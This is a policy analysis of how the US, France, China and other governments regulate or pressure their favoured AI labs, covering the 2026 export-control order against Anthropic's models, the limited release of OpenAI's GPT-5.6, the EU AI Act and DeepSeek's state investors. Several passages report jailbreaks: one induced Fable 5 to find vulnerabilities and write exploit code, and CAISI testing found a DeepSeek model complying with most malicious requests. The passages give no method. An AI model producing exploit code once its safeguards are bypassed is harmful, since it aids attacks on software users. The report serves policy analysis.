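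Commerce officials had already shown how contact with a champion can affect enforcement. They spent months investigating suspected chip smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer where the woman had worked. The New York Times found that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce officials. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's return, Commerce placed Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

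Trump's rescue restored Huang as Nvidia's leader and recovered much of the company's share price, but Huang's reinstatement also strengthened a push in Congress for chip controls in the annual defence bill. Members of both parties were already angry about the H200 approvals, and the Republican speaker and the House Democratic leader both supported adding some controls. Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips were, and its board created a committee on export controls. Huang testified in early December but did little to reassure lawmakers, according to the Associated Press.

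### Why a lab might ask for federal rules

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This was a large change from March 2025, when Lehane offered only voluntary cooperation in return for preemption. OpenAI's position on who should write the rules had changed less. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that OpenAI wanted AI regulated solely at the federal level, while Anthropic supported New York's and California's laws.

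Both companies appeared on the reported list of national champions, so champion status alone cannot explain why they disagree about state law. Large developers also do not resist every restriction. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits, which are among the lighter restrictions.

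For a frontier lab, preemption is worth most as protection against what states might do next, because existing state laws are a modest burden. Few of them deal with catastrophic risk, and those of California, New York and Illinois that do are similar enough that Obernolte and Trahan could turn them into one federal standard. A lab could still sincerely want one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone and estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions.

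OpenAI's position therefore probably reflects both motives. A federal rule would bind its American rivals too, and a federal ceiling would stop California from imposing stricter rules. Trahan's revision would separate the two motives, because it keeps the federal duties and removes the ceiling. A lab that supported it would be accepting restrictions without getting preemption in return. Even if a lab opposed the revision, it could still show good faith by proposing a uniform federal standard at least as strict as the strictest state law.

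## When governments restrict or pressure the companies they favour

In June 2026 the Trump administration, which was trying to stop the states from regulating AI, restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI without waiting for Congress. It owned no shares in either company, but it had power over them because they depended on it. Labs need licences to export anything officials decide to control, may want military contracts, and need the government's goodwill for permits, chips and their next launch.

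A company will find it hard to refuse a government's request if refusing could lead to something worse. If a successful launch is worth $1 billion a month to OpenAI, which is a rough estimate, a 13-day delay costs it at most about $430 million. Suppose refusing might provoke a formal three-month ban, which would cost $3 billion. The company should then accept the delay if it thinks the chance of a ban is above about 14 per cent. Officials don't have to threaten anything if the company has recently seen them ban a competitor's product.

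### The order of 2 June

Trump called off the 21 May signing of an executive order on testing frontier models because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

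Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can let officials help choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer for the model. The order gave agencies 60 days to design this scheme and ruled out using the relevant section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

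Altman wrote that evening that the order "gets the balance right", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. OpenAI had worked with the White House while officials drafted the order.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and long before the agencies' deadline. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend software against attack. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AISI. The Miami Herald reported, citing a person close to the company, that officials had approved the release.

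Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to keep all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

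The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, by which it privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review traces the Anthropic letter to a regulation on military and intelligence users abroad and to a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls the letter's application to AI models, and to mere access to them, unprecedented.

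Export law clearly covers sending a model's weights abroad. It is much less clear that a company exports anything when a person in another country uses the model, because the model never leaves the company's computers. A reply that contains controlled technical knowledge could arguably count as an export, but most replies contain none. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) identifies the extension of export law to the use of a model as the main legal doubt. Members of Congress raised similar questions with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

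Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to settle the question. The letter took effect immediately, and a PYMNTS article was headlined *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A company in that position has to comply before arguing its case, even if the case is good.

The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise with other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

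If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. An official could still have worried that a method that had extracted something harmless might later extract something dangerous, since the underlying model was far better at attacking software than its predecessors. That is a reasonable argument for a brief halt, but the government never published it or any findings of its own. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress in July that the department had evaluated the risks independently. He also said there had been no interagency review, according to S&P Global. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

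### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was due next. On Wednesday 24 June, Lutnick spoke to Altman and wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Stan (2026) notes in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the choice of offices suggests a concern about cybersecurity and gives no sign of concern about competition or content.

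Altman told employees at a meeting the same day that they needed to work with the administration on whatever safety measures and restrictions it suggested, even if OpenAI disagreed. NDTV's *Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release* attributes this to an unnamed person familiar with the meeting, who also said the first release would go to 20 partners. In a Thursday memo reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not one that strict.

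In public, OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published with the limited release on 26 June, says that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It says OpenAI accepted the process this time because a limited preview was the quickest way to a broad release.

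The government did not have to invoke a law. The agencies had not finished the testing scheme in the June order, and the order ruled out compulsory approval anyway. The Decoder took the episode as a sign of how voluntary the government's review really was. NDTV reported that OpenAI staff were worried the government might treat them as it had treated Anthropic, so the directive probably made the request more persuasive. But it can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had already been working with officials on the launch before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to an Axios source.

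### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the Anthropic order on the day OpenAI began its preview. In a letter quoted by Reddie (2026), he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, almost 19 days after the letter arrived.

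Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, computing power and staff for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

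OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had received a "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the company needed no permission.

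The official was right about the law, but OpenAI's phrase was closer to what happened in practice. The government can deny having blocked a product while a company waits for its consent. This suits officials, because nobody can appeal a decision that the government says it never made. A formal order at least gives lawyers and members of Congress a text to challenge.

### When the government wanted fewer limits

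Four months before these restrictions, the same administration had pressed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions on the use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or to control fully autonomous weapons.

The two positions differ most where the law permits something that the company considers dangerous, or where the law is unclear. The Pentagon's wording leaves those cases to the government, while Anthropic's settles them in the contract. A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and that a commander can't have a company withdrawing a tool during an operation. In Anthropic's favour, no supplier has a duty to sell, and surveillance laws date from a time when the government lacked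 the staff to read everything it collected. AI could remove that practical limit without any change in the law.

On 26 February Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI staff the same evening that the company would seek its own agreement for classified work, one that excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human approval.

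Trump responded the next day by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems. It can shut a company out of defence contracts and subcontracts. The government was therefore using a security measure to punish Anthropic for a disagreement over contract terms. By late June, Semafor was calling the dispute a "legal tussle".

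OpenAI took over the role within hours (Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026)). The agreement extended an existing $200 million contract to classified uses (Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*). Altman admitted the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He told employees that operational decisions belonged to the government. But he hoped good models would keep officials willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them" (Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026)).

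Two hundred million dollars is about half a per cent of the revenue OpenAI expected in 2026, so the money alone is unlikely to make a lab give up a principle. Access to classified work, the respectability it brings and the threat of being blacklisted matter much more, and the government can use all three at almost no cost.

Competition between labs adds to this power. Altman suggested that Musk's xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he was right, any lab that insisted on a limit risked losing the work to one that didn't, and OpenAI had just shown how quickly that could happen. The United States has several frontier labs, so it doesn't depend on any one of them, but officials can also easily find one that will accept their terms. If the law set a limit, or all the labs agreed to one, officials couldn't avoid it by switching labs.

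The government also depended on Anthropic, though less, so it can evidently still need a very capable lab that has fallen out of favour. Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, which suggests that the agencies could not stop using them immediately. Later reports described the National Security Agency using Mythos against Chinese networks, and in June federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5. By November Anthropic was on the reported list of national champions.

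### A lab in favour and a lab out of favour

The June cases are the closest thing to a comparison that this industry offers. The same officials dealt with both models within a fortnight, and Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

| | Anthropic, out of favour | OpenAI, in favour |
|---|---|---|
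| Instrument | Export-control letter with legal force | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after launch, effective at once | Before launch, after talks |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first | About 20 partners |
| Time until general access | Almost 19 days | 13 days |
| Threat for refusing | Criminal charges | None known |
| Known changes | New classifier and four commitments | "Many changes", not described |

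OpenAI clearly got gentler treatment than Anthropic. One possible reason is favouritism. OpenAI was on good enough terms with the White House to discuss a public shareholding, and a 5 per cent version of the idea became public days later. The Pentagon dispute had left Anthropic with few allies in the administration.

But the cases also differed in ways unrelated to favour. Fable 5 was already public when the government learned of a jailbreak, whereas officials could still ask OpenAI to wait. The earlier surprise also gave them good reason to approach the next developer sooner. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they would do the same with any model as capable.

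GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic says it could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and without a jailbreak. If the government was worried about the capability described in the report, it should have restricted both models, but the difference makes sense if it was worried about what else a jailbroken Fable might do. Only the government's own assessment could show which concern it had.

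The government restricted OpenAI despite their good relations. Although it had repeatedly warned against slowing its champions, it delayed the flagship products of two of them. The form of the Anthropic order may partly explain this. The order restricted foreigners, at least on paper, so it fitted the competitive argument by treating the model as a national asset to keep from rivals. American organisations then regained access to Mythos 5 before Anthropic's international partners did. Officials who would oppose a general safety law because they thought it would help China could support an export control as a defence against China.

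### Safety or obedience

The restrictions led to some real precautions. OpenAI used the preview for further testing by human experts, and CAISI examined GPT-5.6 before the limits ended. Anthropic's promise to show officials its safeguards as well as its models may be more useful than the new classifier, because officials who know only what a model can do cannot judge how easily a criminal could use those capabilities.

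The Anthropic order may not have removed much danger. The new classifier blocks one technique, but Anthropic's evidence suggests that any attacker could use a cheaper model instead. The classifier also refuses some requests from legitimate programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the order to withdraw the product, which came from CAISI's own department.

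Anthropic also warned that the standard was unworkable because it doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. A rule that recalls a product over any jailbreak would therefore halt every launch. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale to separate trivial jailbreaks from serious ones. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government could adopt such a scale and announce in advance what score would trigger a recall, though it should be wary of letting the companies set the threshold.

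Neither lab objected to government power itself. Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Even Brad Carson, who campaigns for stricter AI rules, told CNN that the government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He thought recalling a dangerous model was entirely appropriate if the government did it openly and fairly.

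His complaint concerns safety as well as fairness. According to NDTV's source, labs did not know whom in government to brief, when, or in how much detail. Anthropic had briefed officials for weeks and still lost its product three days after launch. A lab that learns from this will put more effort into its relations with the commerce secretary, and may hesitate to volunteer a weakness that someone could use against it. Published criteria would give it a reason to put that effort into safeguards instead.

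The government also applied its pressure almost entirely to releases, specifically to who would receive a model and when. An approved list of customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in in July, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. The government could have used the same informal power to ask how labs were testing their most capable models internally.

Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by September and that the White House did not plan to publish it. The administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated at its "critical" level of cyber capability. Altman agreed that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He may well have wanted a model that dangerous to be reviewed. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders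 can tell that OpenAI complied but not what standard Astra had to meet.

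## How France, China and other countries have treated their own champions

American officials could restrict Anthropic or OpenAI knowing that other American labs would keep competing. France has only one frontier lab, Mistral, and a rule that crippled it would leave the country dependent on foreign models. In the trade models of Barrett and of Brander and Spencer, a country with a single champion also has more reason to regulate it lightly. If state backing makes governments lenient, the effect should be easy to find in France.

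### The French state and Mistral

President Emmanuel Macron wanted French AI champions before France had one. *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, an essay by von Thun published by the AI Now Institute, traces his government's AI spending to 2018, when Macron announced €1.5 billion of public money. The government added €1.5 billion in 2021 and over €1 billion in 2023 for research clusters, open-source AI and state supercomputers.

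Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, joined its first funding round that June, and Mistral did some of its early work on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the EU helped fund. In February 2025 Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The armed forces ministry later signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models. ABC Color's *El grupo francés de IA Mistral consigue 3.000 millones de euros* (2026) describes Macron as a constant supporter who sees Mistral as Europe's sovereign way into an industry that American and Chinese companies dominate.

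Public bodies own little of Mistral. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung led the round with the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* also lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg as a new investor. The whole round bought at most about 14 per cent of the company, and only part of the money was public. The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML had bought 11 per cent a year earlier.

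American, Asian and Gulf investors also own shares in Mistral, which led Boero (2026) to ask in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* whether the "French champion" is still French. The trade models predict less protection for a company with foreign owners. France protects Mistral anyway, so France's main motive is probably independence from foreign suppliers.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is counting on European governments' fear of relying on American and Chinese products. The Straits Times reports that Washington's June order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's models increased that fear. The American security restriction thus made Mistral more valuable to the French government.

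### The attempt to exempt foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and designed it around uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Parliament later pushed for requirements on foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a compromise with stricter requirements for the most powerful models.

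In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing that binding rules apply only to applications of AI, because they argued the risk lay there "rather than in the technology itself". For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

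That argument works well for a hiring tool. The same model may be harmless when it drafts a job advertisement and unfair when it rejects applicants, and only the company that uses it for hiring can check whether it is fair. But the argument works badly for a model that can help someone attack a computer network, because every product built on the model has the same danger and a small company building one of them can't retrain the model. If the developer has published the weights, an attacker can use the model directly.

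von Thun cites reports that Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, lobbied their governments heavily for this approach. Mistral's adviser Cédric O, who had also invested in the company, was a former French digital minister. This looks like a straightforward case of a champion persuading its government to weaken a safety law, and von Thun, a critic of corporate power, largely presents it that way.

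The national champions may have turned a general dislike of regulation into a specific demand about foundation models, but they did not create the dislike. Cédric O called the European habit of putting "regulation before innovation" nonsense in 2021, when he was a French minister, about a year and a half before Mistral existed. In June 2023, when Mistral was two months old, Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken were among the companies that signed an open letter warning that the EU's AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Italy joined France and Germany in the November 2023 paper on foundation models, although it had no lab comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

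Parliament and civil society groups resisted the attempt, and the deal of December 2023 kept binding duties for model developers. Macron warned that the EU would have to re-evaluate the law if it drove away Europe's AI pioneers. In February 2024, weeks after the member states had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, including a €15 million investment from the American company. This angered some members of the European Parliament, who had spent months hearing that lighter rules would free Europe from American technology companies. Later that year Aleph Alpha, the champion Germany had fought for, largely gave up competing to build general models.

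### What the Act requires of Mistral

Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, follow copyright law and summarise their training data. Developers who release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from the first two duties, which helps Mistral because it publishes the weights of many of its models.

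The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. By this estimate, Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024 with 123 billion parameters, would cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 13.6 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a leading model of that time. Mistral has not published the number of tokens it used, but Epoch AI estimated the model's training computation at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The stricter tier exempted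 everything Mistral had released when the negotiators agreed on it, but it probably covered the company's best model within eight months. If a lagging champion catches up, a fixed threshold no longer exempts it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €1 billion, Mistral could pay at most €30 million, or 1 per cent of what it raised in September. The Act also allows orders to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost Mistral far more.

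### Signing the code and asking for delay

On 3 July 2025 Arthur Mensch of Mistral and more than forty other European chief executives asked the European Commission to postpone the main parts of the AI Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models. Later that month Mistral signed the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to meeting those duties. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework, test for risks such as help with chemical weapons or loss of human control, and bring in outside evaluators.

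Mistral may have signed without changing its mind, because the law was about to apply anyway and the code offered signatories a simpler way to prove that they complied. Still, signing was optional. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Mistral sells itself to European governments as the trustworthy local supplier, and rejecting a European code would have made that harder. Having state customers may therefore have made it more willing to accept a restriction, which is consistent with the argument about reputation.

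The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave companies part of the delay they wanted. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as machinery, it postponed them by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. The executives had requested 24 months. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent.

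The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. On 2 August 2026, six days after it took effect, the Commission gained the power to demand information from model developers, fine them, evaluate their models and order a model's withdrawal. The EU had postponed the rules for applications and begun enforcing those for models, almost the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, when they wanted to regulate applications and spare the models.

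The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, and large manufacturers, several governments and American officials all wanted changes. These factors explain the Omnibus better than Mistral's lobbying does. Mistral gains from it mainly through its customers, since it builds tailored systems for industrial companies that would otherwise have faced the high-risk duties sooner.

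On this record, Mistral changed the law rather little. The open-source exemption suits the company, but many other developers had asked for it, and the idea of stricter duties for the most powerful models predated the November paper. The main obstacle was institutional, since France cannot write EU law alone, Parliament has to agree, and most member states have no frontier lab to protect. If France had passed its own law in 2023, it might well have relied on self-regulation. The Commission has held its new powers for only a few months, and an official deciding whether to withdraw a model made by Europe's leading lab would face much stronger pressure than one drafting a general rule.

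### The Chinese state's shares in DeepSeek

China's government holds shares in a frontier lab, a step the US government has only discussed. China launched its National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) from the latest of its large state semiconductor funds. In October 2026 an official said the fund had backed good projects but did not name the companies or give the amounts, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

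TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that China's state AI fund is among the investors in Kling, a maker of video-generating models. The fund's best-known holding is in DeepSeek, which for years took no outside money. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) relays a report that the state fund alone invested directly in DeepSeek's first round in June, with voting rights and no ban on selling. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, accept a five-year ban on selling and give up any vote.

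Reuters could not verify this at the time, but the company registry later confirmed the fund's direct holding. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts the stake at about 0.28 per cent. The fund paid about 980 million yuan, less than 2 per cent of its capital. That price is consistent with the valuation of 351 billion yuan that AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) drew from the accounts of a luggage maker that had also invested.

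A second round followed in the autumn. The amounts below come mainly from 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), and the figure for the state's share comes from 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation of DeepSeek | About 351 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
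| Share of the money from state-backed investors | 2 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Votes for state-backed investors | About 0.28 per cent, held by the national fund | None |

The second-round investors own about 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a holding partnership, so the state-backed ones among them own about 4.7 per cent. New shares diluted the national fund's holding to about 0.23 per cent. All state-backed investors therefore own roughly 4.9 per cent, almost exactly the proportion OpenAI offered the US government, but this stake is divided among several shareholders. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場* names China Mobile and the broker CITIC Securities, with 8 billion yuan each, as well as China Telecom and China Life.

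If a safety order reduced DeepSeek's value by a tenth, these investors would together lose about 3 billion yuan, or $450 million. That is trivial for the Chinese government, as the equivalent loss on OpenAI shares would be for the US government.

Liang, not the state, seems to have set the terms. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that DeepSeek screened its investors, gave them little information and left almost no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Liang had suspended the talks in July, partly because he was annoyed that remarks attributed to him had spread online. He also told investors that research would come before short-term profit and that he would keep releasing models openly.

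In China, the state can gain power over a company with a tiny shareholding. In 2021 a state investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. The reports on DeepSeek mention a vote but not a board seat.

### Platform state capitalism

Zhang (2026) argues in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that the investment was never simply a way to support a champion. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and S. Alex Yang of London Business School compare the Chinese government to the operator of a large digital platform. Under what they call "platform state capitalism", the government attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave.

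On this account, DeepSeek is valuable because it helps other Chinese companies. Developers around the world use its open models. If those models run best on Chinese chips, developers will buy more of the chips and build more software for them. DeepSeek has already worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend processors. The national fund, financed with money from a semiconductor fund, has an interest in wider use of Chinese chips.

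The theory predicts that Beijing will sometimes hold a champion back for the good of the wider industry. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei chips, which did not work well enough. The government seems to have tolerated a delay to a national champion, although American politicians treat any such delay as unacceptable. Its aim was self-sufficiency, and safety is not known to have played a part.

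There is also some evidence for the barrier to leaving. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), which summarises a Fortune article, reports that strategic AI companies have needed official approval to take American investment since April 2026. It adds that deals involving government-linked investors rose from fewer than 10 a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025.

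The shareholding probably explains little of this influence. DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Huawei's chips before the fund became a shareholder, and a quarter of a per cent of the vote is too small to decide anything. Chinese officials can act through permits, chip supplies and informal guidance whether or not they own shares. Zhang, who wrote before the first round closed, warns that an American government with a stake in a lab may hesitate to intervene on safety. She doesn't apply the warning to China, where colleagues of the officials who could intervene would hold the shares. A government that can overrule any company may have less need to worry about its investment, but this matters for safety only if it wants to restrict the company.

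### What a Chinese model must refuse

State-backed labs in China must follow binding rules on what their models produce. Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. DeepSeek has no known exemption from them. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Its service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state.

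A 2024 technical standard shows how the assessment works. It lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is content that violates core socialist values. The others include discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of other people's rights. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also prepares questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

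Such pass rates suit content control. If a chatbot with millions of users gives a few forbidden answers, officials can correct it, and most users will never see those answers. A pass rate of 95 per cent gives much less protection against a catastrophe, because one useful answer may be enough to cause it. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined attacker learns from failed ones.

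The 2024 standard mentions deception of humans, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons only as risks that developers should watch. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials updated in 2025, discusses loss of control and such weapons at greater length, but it is not binding.

DeepSeek's models show how far safety restrictions and political restrictions can diverge. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the company's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI is not a neutral judge, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The same model's answers matched the Chinese government's positions on many political questions.

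The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A lab can train and test a dangerous model internally without registering it, and foreigners who download DeepSeek's weights can remove any refusals trained into the model.

Chinese regulators relaxed the Measures to help industry. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and set specific fines. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy and dropped those fines, but it kept the political requirements. A government that backs its AI companies may therefore loosen rules that slow growth while keeping those that protect its own power. Counting restrictions without considering their purpose would make China look much stricter on safety than it is.

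Beijing also defends DeepSeek abroad. When the United States banned its agencies from using the company's models in October 2026, China said it would protect its firms, according to headlines carried with Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026).

### Britain, South Korea and India

Britain has delayed its AI safety law even though it has no independent champion to protect. Its best-known lab, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government also wanted American companies to invest in British data centres, which, as Kalash notes, it treats as critical national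 infrastructure. This suggests that a country can go easy on another country's champions if it needs their investment. Britain has still funded AISI to test frontier models.

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act at about the same time as it chose its champions. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

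Korea's safety duty barely affects the companies that the government supports. In August 2025 the government picked five teams to build Korean models with publicly funded chips. One of them, SK Telecom, entered a model that uses about 33 billion parameters for each token. By the same estimate as for Mistral, the model would have to be trained on about 500 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than ten times what leading developers have disclosed using. Korea may have set the threshold high to spare its own companies, or it may have copied the figure from American proposals.

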